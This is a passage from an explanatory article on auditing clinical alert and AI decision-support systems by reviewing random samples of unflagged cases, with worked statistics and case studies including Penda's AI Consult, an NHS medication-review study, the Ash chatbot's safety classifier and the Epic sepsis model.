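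The less careful model is still useful for deciding which charts people should read. The network could split the charts into two bands, the 1,000 marked charts and the other 48,000, and have the reviewers read 100 from the first and 500 from the second. The standard error would fall to about 77, which is lower than the simple formula gives even with the more careful model.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. Its method selects which of several models to use for each case, and is more likely to request a human label when the models' answers are less certain. The paper tests the method on three health care tasks, including estimating how often AI-written summaries agreed with the laboratory results in the record. The confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those from a similar method that used one model. Narrowing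 an interval by 40% with human labels alone would require almost three times as many labels. None of the tasks involved estimating how many cases an alert had missed, so the gain for that use is unknown.

These methods depend on conditions that a hospital could easily break. The human-read charts have to be a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. Brawand and colleagues also require that every case keep some chance of human review, however confident the models are, since a confident model can be wrong. The hospital also can't use the same charts both to improve the model and to correct it, which Song and colleagues call double-dipping. If engineers rewrote the model's instructions until it agreed with the reviewers on all 600 charts, the correction would shrink to zero while the model still made mistakes on the other 48,400.

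*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed. These reduce to the ordinary formulas when the model's answers are uninformative. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) addresses the same question for expert ratings and concludes that experts remain the standard in areas such as safety assessment.

A hospital that relied on a model alone would need a larger sample in which no errors were found, because the model would miss some. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated the sample sizes needed when looking for flaws in tests of AI systems. To rule out a flaw rate above 5%, a perfect reader would need to check 59 records and find no flaws. They estimate that people who catch 80% of flaws would need about 75 such records, and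 a model that catches half would need about 120.

### What an audit costs

If a reviewer needs five minutes per chart, reviewing 600 unflagged charts takes 50 hours. The network already spends about 83 hours a year reviewing its 1,000 flagged charts, so the sample would increase this workload by 60%.

The network could instead read fewer flagged charts. A random sample of 400 would estimate PPV to within about three percentage points, and reviewers could use the time saved to read 600 unflagged charts. The network could then estimate sensitivity without extra reviewing time, though its PPV estimate would be slightly less precise. This approach makes sense only if reviewers read flagged charts solely to evaluate the system. If they also phone clinics about dangerous prescriptions, every flagged chart they skip could leave a patient at risk.

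### When to repeat it

An audit's results apply only to the version of the system it tested. Suppose the reviewers find three missed errors, all involving warfarin, and the engineers add a rule that catches them. If the network tested the new version on the same 600 charts, it would find no missed errors, because the engineers had designed the rule around those charts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh charts after every redesign that draws on an audit's results. The old charts are still useful for developing the next version.

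One sample can serve several versions if the network specifies them all before anyone reads a chart. For example, the network may be choosing among thresholds of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Of the charts sampled from visits that scored below 0.80, those that scored below 0.60 are a random sample of the visits that the lowest threshold would leave unflagged, so reviewers need to read each chart only once. Testing several versions requires stronger evidence for each. To put an upper bound of 0.5% on the unflagged error rate for ten versions at once, the network would need 1,058 clean charts for each version instead of 598.

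The network can avoid this penalty by setting its target for missed errors in advance and testing the thresholds in order. It starts with the lowest, which flags the most visits, and moves up until one fails. It then adopts the last threshold that passed.

A system's performance can change as patients, equipment and clinical practice change, even if the system stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review that found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. The paper proposes two kinds of test. The first checks whether the incoming data have changed, which often requires no chart review and can run frequently. If the data have changed, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a preset amount,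 which requires chart review. A hospital could use the first test to decide when to bring forward its next sample.

Small annual samples are poor at detecting a decline. Suppose the reviewers find three errors in 600 charts one year and eight in 600 the next, while the number of confirmed errors stays at 800. Estimated sensitivity falls from 77% to 55%, but if nothing had changed, eight or more of the 11 errors would still fall in the second year about one time in nine. The network should therefore read more charts before concluding that the system has got worse. If nothing suggests a change, it can combine the two years for a more precise estimate.

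### Samples for particular groups of patients

Dolin and colleagues also warn that an alert's average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients. Sensitivity can differ greatly between groups, as the Epic sepsis model's did between older and younger patients. But a sample large enough to estimate sensitivity across a whole network is usually too small to estimate it for each group.

Suppose patients over 80 account for 10% of the network's unflagged visits, or 4,900. A random sample of 600 would include about 60 of them. If all 60 charts were clean, the upper limit on the error rate would be 5%, or about 245 missed errors in this group alone, which is the same as the limit for the entire network if all 600 charts were clean. To lower the group's limit to 0.5%, the reviewers would have to read about 600 charts from patients over 80.

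Few hospitals can afford that for every group. Using a model to help choose the charts can make the problem worse. If its uncertainty estimates are wrong for some patients, people may read too few of those patients' charts. Brawand and colleagues recommend checking the estimates separately for each group. If the invented network can pay for only one extra sample, a good choice would be patients who get prescriptions from several providers, because their medication lists are the most likely to be incomplete.

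## When reviewers are wrong about the chart

A random sample of unflagged charts gives the right answer only if reviewers judge each chart correctly, as the invented network's reviewers have so far. Suppose instead that they find every real treatment error but also report an error in 2% of the charts that have none. World A has 48,800 unflagged charts without errors, so this would add 976 false errors to the 200 real ones. An estimate from a random sample would therefore be about 1,176 missed errors instead of 200.

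| | World A, true | World A, as reviewed | World B, true | World B, as reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged error rate | 0.4% | 2.4% | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| Missed errors | 200 | 1,176 | 3,200 | 4,116 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% | 20% | 16% |

The mistakes distort the estimate for the better system most, because its unflagged charts contain so few real errors that false findings outnumber them. PPV barely changes, because only 200 flagged charts were clean and wrongly finding errors in 2% of them adds only four false findings. A review of flagged charts alone therefore shows little sign that reviewers are too quick to find errors.

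Estimates of preventable deaths in US hospitals have the same problem, because most rely on one to three physicians' opinions of each death. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculate that a majority vote of three reviewers can overstate the rate by 50% to 100%. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below about 20% and reviewers agree only moderately.

Reviewers also overlook real errors. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated each of 480 deaths. A single reviewer recognised only a quarter of the possibly preventable ones, according to a very imprecise estimate from a statistical model. Overlooked errors don't bias sensitivity if reviewers miss the same share in flagged and unflagged charts, because both counts shrink in proportion. But reviewers who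 can see the alerts know where to look in the flagged charts, so they will probably miss a larger share of errors in the unflagged ones, which makes the system look more sensitive than it is.

### Correcting for known mistakes

If the network knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct the estimate. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in a tutorial:

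true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity here describe the reviewers, not the alert. The numerator subtracts the false findings that would occur if every chart were clean, and the denominator adjusts for the reviewers' overall accuracy. In World A, the reviewers have 100% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so the formula gives (0.024 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 0.41%, the true rate, which corresponds to 200 missed errors.

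The correction is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. The next table keeps the observed rate at 2.4% and changes only the network's estimate of how often its reviewers wrongly find an error.

| Assumed false findings in clean charts | Corrected missed errors | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 693 | 54% |
| 1.5% | 448 | 64% |
| 2% | 200 | 80% |
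| 2.5% | −50 | impossible |

To measure a 2% false-finding rate to within half a percentage point, the network would have to test its reviewers on about 3,000 charts known to be clean. Even if it knew the rate exactly, false findings would add noise. With a sample of 600 charts, the standard error would be about 310 missed errors, compared with 127 for perfect reviewers. The network would need about six times as many charts to reduce the standard error to 127.

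Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

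Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) object in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the Rogan-Gladen estimator often gives negative rates and treats the test's accuracy as exactly known. The second objection applies only to the simpler version, since Rogan and Gladen also provided a formula that includes uncertainty about accuracy. An interval that includes this uncertainty may still be too wide to be useful. For a condition as rare as a missed error, it is better to prevent false findings than to subtract them afterwards.

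The network could do that by having a second person check every chart in which the first reviewer found an error. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* describes a review in which doctors discussed with an expert every death they considered at all avoidable, partly to reduce false positives. In World A, the network would recheck only about 14 of 600 charts. If the second reader rejected nine out of ten false findings and kept all the real ones, estimated sensitivity would rise from 40% to 73%. The network should apply the same check to flagged charts, or it will hold flagged and unflagged charts to different standards.

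### How often reviewers agree

Most charts have no answer key, so researchers usually measure whether two reviewers agree. In the study of AI Consult at Penda Health, Korom and colleagues had physicians rate 5,666 randomly chosen visits on five-point scales, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. For 1,387 of the visits, two physicians gave independent ratings. Their agreement on whether an error was present, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.22 for treatment, 0.23 for diagnosis, 0.26 for history-taking and 0.29 for investigations.

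Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each find an error in half of 100 charts. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 61, kappa is (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.22, the same as for Penda's treatment errors.

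Penda's raters were better prepared than most hospital reviewers would be, with reference examples for each score, training by video call and regular sessions for questions. Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits. On history errors, each model's ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more than the physicians' ratings agreed with one another (kappas of 0.28 and 0.31, against 0.26). A model is therefore a plausible extra rater, but it could make the same mistakes as the physicians.

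Kappa does not translate directly into a false-finding rate, because it also depends on how common errors are. If two of the network's imperfect reviewers read the same unflagged charts in World A and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 96% of the charts, but kappa would be 0.17. Nearly all of that agreement would be on clean charts, and chance alone would produce 95% agreement. Errors were much more common in Penda's visits, so rarity does not explain the low kappas there.

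Reviewers can differ widely on the same cases. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians judge whether medical care had caused each of 319 poor outcomes after a hospital stay. One physician blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and the 30 physicians did not unanimously blame care in any case. Individual specificity, estimated with a model that inferred the likely truth from the pattern of votes, ranged from 50% to 98%.

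Forster and colleagues calculate that if three out of three average reviewers call a case an adverse event, they are more than 95% likely to be right. The probability is that high because almost half of the cases in the study were adverse events. Among World A's unflagged charts, where 0.4% contain an error, three reviewers who agreed on an error would be right only about 18% of the time, and seven would have to agree to pass 95%. Even that assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if some charts mislead everyone.

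Narrower questions help reviewers agree. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) report in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* that when a hospital committee re-examined 50 records of patients who had died, kappa was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred but 0.32 for whether it was preventable. The network's reviewers will probably agree more often on "Did the clinician prescribe an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin?" than on "Was the treatment appropriate?"

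Reviewers can also reconsider their disagreements. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappas between pairs of reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after the reviewers re-rated cases. Some of that increase may come from one reviewer deferring to another, so the network should keep the original verdicts too.

### Hiding the flag and the outcome

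Reviewers have a reason to look for an error if they know the system flagged the chart, and to move on if they know it did not. Both tendencies make the system look better than it is, because they raise its measured PPV and hide the cases it missed. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards an answer one has already seen.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and, after a six-week break, read them again with an AI system's output. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, both moving towards the AI's own 69% and 96%. With the AI's output, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed earlier.

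The usual remedy is to shuffle flagged and unflagged charts and hide the flags from reviewers. Korom and colleagues went further and did not tell their raters that AI Consult existed. In the invented network, hiding a flag also requires removing its traces, such as a note that a reviewer phoned the clinic about warfarin.

Reviewers of a shuffled pile might start to see errors in clean charts if errors are common in the pile. Half of the women in the mammogram study had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. When other radiologists first read the same images during routine screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it. The study's readers also lacked earlier images, which may explain part of the difference. If the network mixed 400 flagged charts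 with 600 unflagged ones, about a third of the charts would contain an error, compared with about 8% if the mix had only 60 flagged charts.

Knowing the patient's outcome can also sway reviewers. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. The same decisions averaged 6.26 out of 10 with a good outcome and 5.25 with a bad one. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* also found such effects in judgments of acute care. It suggests that the effects may be stronger with real records, because a longer record gives a reviewer who knows the outcome more places to find apparent warning signs.

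This bias would affect unflagged charts more than flagged ones. Because alerts prevent some harm, a bleed is more likely to follow an unflagged prescription, and reviewers who know about the bleed will judge that prescription more harshly. The network can avoid this by showing reviewers each chart as it stood when the clinician made the decision. That works for treatment errors, but a reviewer deciding whether a patient had sepsis may need laboratory results that arrived the next day.

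### The NHS medication-review study

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 100% for a language model's medication reviews. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found an issue and 12 of the 71 in whom the clinician found none.

The researchers chose 300 patients from a set of 200,000. A hundred matched a rule for risky prescribing, such as warfarin with an antibiotic. Another hundred matched no rule but resembled those patients in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their doctors. The last hundred also matched no rule, and included 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had not. The researchers then excluded 23 patients, mostly for poor data, which left 277.

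Because the sample contained so many complex patients, the researchers used the last hundred to estimate performance among patients who matched no rule. The clinician found no issue in any of the 44 remaining unflagged patients in that group. If the clinician made no mistakes, this result would put the error rate among unflagged patients below about 6.6%. The model flagged 46% of such patients, so sensitivity would still be at least 92%. The small sample is therefore not the main reason to doubt the 100% sensitivity.

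A bigger problem is that the clinician saw the model's analysis before recording any findings. The review software first showed the patient's record alone, but at that stage the clinician decided only whether it held enough information for a judgment. The next screen showed the model's analysis beside the record, and the clinician then graded the model's findings and noted anything it had missed. If the model overlooked a problem and its analysis led the clinician to overlook it too, that miss would count as a correct negative.

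Normand and colleagues tried to measure this anchoring by running the model ten times on each patient. When the model had not flagged a patient at first, it flagged that patient in 37% of later runs. From this inconsistency, they calculated that the model should have agreed with the clinician on about 87.8% of patients, but the run the clinician saw agreed on 95.7%. They treat the 7.9-percentage-point gap as the minimum effect of anchoring. The calculation is rough, but the reasoning is sound, because a clinician the model had not influenced should agree with a new run about as often as with the one they saw.

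The clinician was willing to disagree with the model. They rejected its flags on 12 patients, and in 28 others they found issues it had missed, although everything it had named was correct. They also disagreed with the written rules, judging that only 7 of the 10 patients selected for taking warfarin with an antibiotic needed a change. A second clinician might have judged differently, but the study had only one because few people had access to the data and time was short. The sensitivity figure would have been much more credible if the clinician had recorded a verdict on the first screen, before the analysis appeared.

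### What the chart leaves out

Even a careful, blinded reviewer can judge only what someone wrote down. The NHS records contained coded entries but no free-text notes, and the codes were a poor guide to what had happened. Medication changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none.

Full notes also have gaps. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with video recordings for 49 visits by US veterans. The notes omitted most of the issues patients raised, and nearly half contained information the researchers could not verify. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a comparison in which records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 29% of conversations about alcohol.

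Gaps in the chart can mislead reviewers in either direction. If a clinician warned a patient about bleeding and arranged a blood test by phone but wrote neither down, the reviewer may see an error where there was none. If a patient mentioned a symptom that never reached the notes, a wrong diagnosis may look reasonable.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell whether a chart contains an error. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* audited 1,753 records and found 27.9% inconclusive for medication errors. The network should let its reviewers answer "cannot tell" and report how much those charts could change the estimates. With 30 inconclusive charts among the 600 sampled in World A, estimated sensitivity would be about 80% if all 30 were clean and 23% if all 30 contained an error.

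Some errors can't be seen in the chart. If a patient's medication list omits warfarin, a prescription for an antibiotic can look ordinary to both the system and the reviewers, and adding a second reader or hiding the flag doesn't help. If World A had another 200 such errors, the system's true sensitivity would be 800 / 1,200, or 67%, but even perfect reviewers who read all 49,000 unflagged charts would still report 80%.

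## What audits found when they included unflagged cases

In early 2025, Penda Health evaluated AI Consult, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and gave green, yellow or red responses. Physicians judged visits regardless of the colour the software had given them. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians to see the responses. For the other half, the software logged its responses without showing them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

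People who looked only at AI Consult's responses had good reasons to trust it. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts ended almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally high quality, and began coaching clinicians to act on them. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20% in the group with access, while it stayed at 40% in the group without it. Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated only one in eight.

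Unlike the staff's review, the physicians' ratings could show how many errors AI Consult had marked yellow or green, because they came from a random sample of 5,666 visits. For each category, the table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by AI Consult's final response.

| Type of error | Final response red | Final response yellow | Final response green |
|---|---|---|---|
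| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

Errors in treatment, diagnosis and history-taking were each at least twice as common after a red response as after a green one. But a third of visits with a green response for treatment contained a treatment error.

A review of red visits alone would have found a PPV of 68% for treatment errors. About 53% of all visits in this comparison contained a treatment error, so a red visit was only about 15 percentage points more likely to contain one than a visit picked at random.

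### How many treatment errors ended in red

The widths of the published confidence intervals imply roughly how many visits had each colour, which allows an estimate of sensitivity for treatment errors.

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 550 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Visits with a treatment error | 375 | 970 | 170 |
| Share of all visits | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| Share of visits with an error | 25% | 64% | 11% |

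If only red counts as a flag, AI Consult has a PPV of 68% and a sensitivity of about 25%, close to World B in the invented network. If yellow counts too, sensitivity rises to about 89%, but the system flags 82% of visits. Flagging that many visits at random would catch about 82% of the errors.

These estimates probably understate what AI Consult first detected, because they use its final response. If a clinician saw a red alert about an unnecessary antibiotic and withdrew the prescription, AI Consult would run again and probably return green. The physicians would find no error, so the visit would count as green without an error, even though the software had detected one.

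This could happen only in the group with access, since nobody in the silent group saw an alert. The published table pools the two groups, so it cannot give the cleaner estimate from the silent group alone. The table also seems to cover only the main study period, from 1 March to 18 April, when the coaching was under way. Its interval widths fit about 3,000 rated visits, not all 5,666.

Pairs of physicians often disagreed about treatment errors (kappa 0.22), so some of the errors they found in green visits were probably not real errors. Random mistakes like these make groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference between red and green visits may be larger than the table shows.

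For investigations (laboratory tests and scans), the colour of the response did not predict errors. A review of only the red visits would have found an error in 29% of them, which would be a respectable PPV for a rare problem. Comparing them with green visits shows that errors were no more common after a red response. Only about 70 visits were red, and the 95% interval for their error rate was 20% to 41%, so a modest difference could still exist. But the yellow and green groups had about 800 visits each, and their error rates were nearly the same.

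A difference in definitions may be partly responsible. The physicians' rating scale counted a missing test as an error but not an unnecessary one, so an alert about an unnecessary test would have looked like a false alarm.

### Errors that remained

Because the physicians rated random visits from both groups, Korom and colleagues could also test whether access to AI Consult reduced errors overall, including the kinds it tended to miss. Clinicians with access made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors. About 49% of their visits still contained a treatment error, compared with about 57% of visits in the group without access. The physicians judged each visit from its notes, and clinicians with access wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in record-keeping.

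Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout. In three reports from the silent group, the logs contained red alerts that might have prevented the problem if the clinician had seen them. One of these reports concerned a young adult with chest pain who died. In three reports from the group with access, AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer course. These involved a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection.

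The random sample implies that more than 1,000 visits in the main period had both a treatment error and a green final response. Most of those errors were probably too minor for anyone to report, but a hospital that relied on staff reports would have known of only a few misses.

### Later results for AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics that began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. A failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients regardless of the colour AI Consult had given their visit, so the result includes harm from errors the tool missed.

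Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had access and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with access, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a modest one. Fewer errors in the notes may not lead to measurably better outcomes within two weeks, especially when most patients recover anyway.

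The trial's safety review of the advice covered only flagged visits. A panel of family physicians read 1,000 responses that came with red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these visits, and the panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This is evidence that clinicians ignored good advice.

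The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits across both groups. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release these ratings, along with AI Consult's colours, within a year of publication. Other researchers could then estimate how often green visits in the trial contained errors.

Reading the advice can also reveal harm that the system itself introduces. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In another 118 encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final version. A search for missed errors in unflagged visits would not measure this trade-off.

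### The Ash chatbot audit

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, has two safeguards, and either can fail. A safety classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot can also give crisis resources in its replies, such as the number of the US crisis line. If the classifier misses a case, the user may still get help from the chatbot.

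In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of failure in 20,000 real conversations. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, and all the conversations came from users who had agreed to share data for research. A second language model, called the judge, read each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

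| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. A review of only the cases it flagged would have found none of them. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot gave crisis resources anyway.

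The September and December counts are not directly comparable. In September, a conversation went to clinicians if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. In December, the judge had to flag it in at least three, because the lower threshold had produced more conversations than the clinicians could keep reviewing. Clinicians may therefore not have read some of the conversations that the classifier missed in December.

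One user devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues do not report the classifier's sensitivity, but their counts give a rough upper limit. If all 456 conversations that both detectors flagged were real cases, the classifier caught 85% (456 of 536) of the real cases the judge flagged. Clinicians did not review those 456, so the true figure could be much lower.

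### What six cases can show

The search could not find cases that both the classifier and the judge had missed, so clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what either had found. Six contained self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

A sensitivity of 100% based on six cases has a 95% interval of 54% to 100%. A judge that caught only 80% of cases would catch six out of six about one time in four. The sample suggests that the 20,000 conversations contained about 200 cases, though the total could plausibly be from about 80 to 430. If there were 200, the 80 known misses would mean the classifier caught at most 60% of them.

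The sample provides little information about how often users at risk get no crisis resources. None of the 600 conversations contained such a failure, so by the rule of three, the upper limit is 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts, so failures could still occur in up to half of those. Based on the six such conversations alone, the upper limit is 39% of users at risk.

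The larger search provides better evidence that these failures are rare, although the rate there also depends on which cases are counted. Stamatis and colleagues report failures in three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, or 0.38%. Clinicians had found no self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 264 of those conversations, so the system had nothing to miss in them. Excluding them raises the rate to 0.56%. Among users whose risk the classifier missed, the rate was 3 in 80, or 3.8%.

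The researchers also adjust for failures the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity was 54%, they estimate about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations instead of three. This assumes that the judge detects failures as readily as other cases, but it may well miss messages obscure enough to get past both the classifier and the chatbot.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a corresponding sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for admitted patients.

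| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Reviewers who checked only flagged cases would have seen just the first row and concluded that the model raised too many false alarms. Raising the threshold in response would probably have added to the 44 missed cases.

The Michigan researchers could count missed cases because they applied a definition of sepsis to every admission, flagged or not. Sepsis suits this method because it usually leaves traces in laboratory results and doctors' orders, which a computer can search. Searching the records of 30,000 patients takes little more effort than searching those of 300. Treatment errors are harder to define this way because judging a prescription often requires someone to read the notes.

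A definition of sepsis based on records also has weaknesses. The definition Tuttle and colleagues used for the model's second version requires staff to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If staff missed a patient's sepsis and the model did not flag it, the patient may not count as a case. An alert can also prompt the orders that make a borderline patient meet the definition. Both effects make the model look more sensitive than it is.

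Later studies found that the first version's performance varied greatly between hospitals. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore could not assume that its results would match Michigan's or Epic's.

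Researchers need outcomes for unflagged patients to calculate AUROC, but AUROC alone does not give the number of missed cases, which also depends on the alert threshold. The studies in the meta-analysis used three different thresholds, so their sensitivities are hard to compare.

The second version seems to rank patients better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. PPV was still low, and the number of alerts was still high. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the second version missed 38% of sepsis cases, compared with 67% for the first version at Michigan. The model may not account for all of this improvement, because the two studies took place at different hospitals and may differ in how they defined sepsis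 and when they counted an alert.

The validation study of the second version recommends that hospitals test the model locally and silence some alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Silencing repeat alerts for a patient whom clinicians are already treating should do little harm. But if a rule also silences some patients' first alerts, sensitivity falls. A hospital that adopts such a rule should recalculate sensitivity using only the alerts that clinicians receive.

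Sensitivity also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. The second version produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 384 scores in a four-day stay. Tuttle and colleagues note that many studies evaluate such models by patient, for example by using each patient's highest score. One high score is then enough to count the patient as detected, even if the other 383 were low. A clinician who checks at a particular moment may see a low score.

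### Three contrasting studies

Reviewing only flagged cases can also make a good system look poor. Trigger tools search medical records for signs of a particular problem, and one such tool for antifungal drugs had a PPV of about 44% but a sensitivity of 97%. About 56 of every 100 records it flagged were false alarms, but it missed only one or two real cases for every 44 it found. A hospital that reviewed only the flagged records might have abandoned the tool because most of its alerts were wrong.

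PPV would also have been a poor way to rank the systems in these studies. AI Consult's red responses for treatment had a higher PPV than the antifungal tool or the Epic model at Michigan, but the lowest estimated sensitivity of the three. The comparison is rough because the systems were built to detect different problems and the sensitivity estimate for AI Consult uses final colours.

A study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, reviewed only 2.2% of the unflagged cases. If the researchers chose them at random, each reviewed case represented about 45 unflagged ones, so finding or overlooking a single embolism would change the estimated number of missed cases by about 45.

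In an emergency-department study, researchers screened charts with fixed rules and then gave the charts that passed to a language model. The sensitivity they measured applies only to the charts that passed the rules. If the rules let through 60% of the charts with a problem and the model caught 90% of those, the published sensitivity would be 90%, but the whole process would catch only 54% of the problems. At the reviewers' median pace of five minutes per case, reading 100 of the excluded charts would have taken a little over eight hours.

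## Other ways to find missed cases

Reading a random sample of unflagged charts takes time, and most of the charts contain no missed cases. Hospitals can also compare the alert with a second detector, follow patients to see who comes to harm, run the system before launch without showing its alerts, test it on invented patients, or collect reports from staff. All these methods can find missed cases, but only some can show how many there are.

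### Comparing two detectors

A radiologist normally reads every scan, whether or not an AI system has flagged it. A hospital can therefore compare the radiologist's reading with the AI result for each scan and have an expert review the disagreements. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a US programme that used software from the company Aidoc to check for bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and fractures in the neck. Over two and a half years, radiologists interpreted 111,674 urgent CT scans alongside the software. The quality team received an automatic email whenever the software had found a likely problem but the radiologist's report was negative and the radiologist had not opened the software's result.

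Only 46 scans needed an extra review for this reason, and in 26 of them the radiologist had missed a real problem.

The 26 missed diagnoses amount to 0.02% of the scans, but this is not the radiologists' miss rate. The programme did not review scans in which both the radiologist and the software had missed the problem, or in which the radiologist had seen the software's result and wrongly dismissed it. The radiologists therefore missed at least 26 problems, but the programme's data do not give a useful upper limit.

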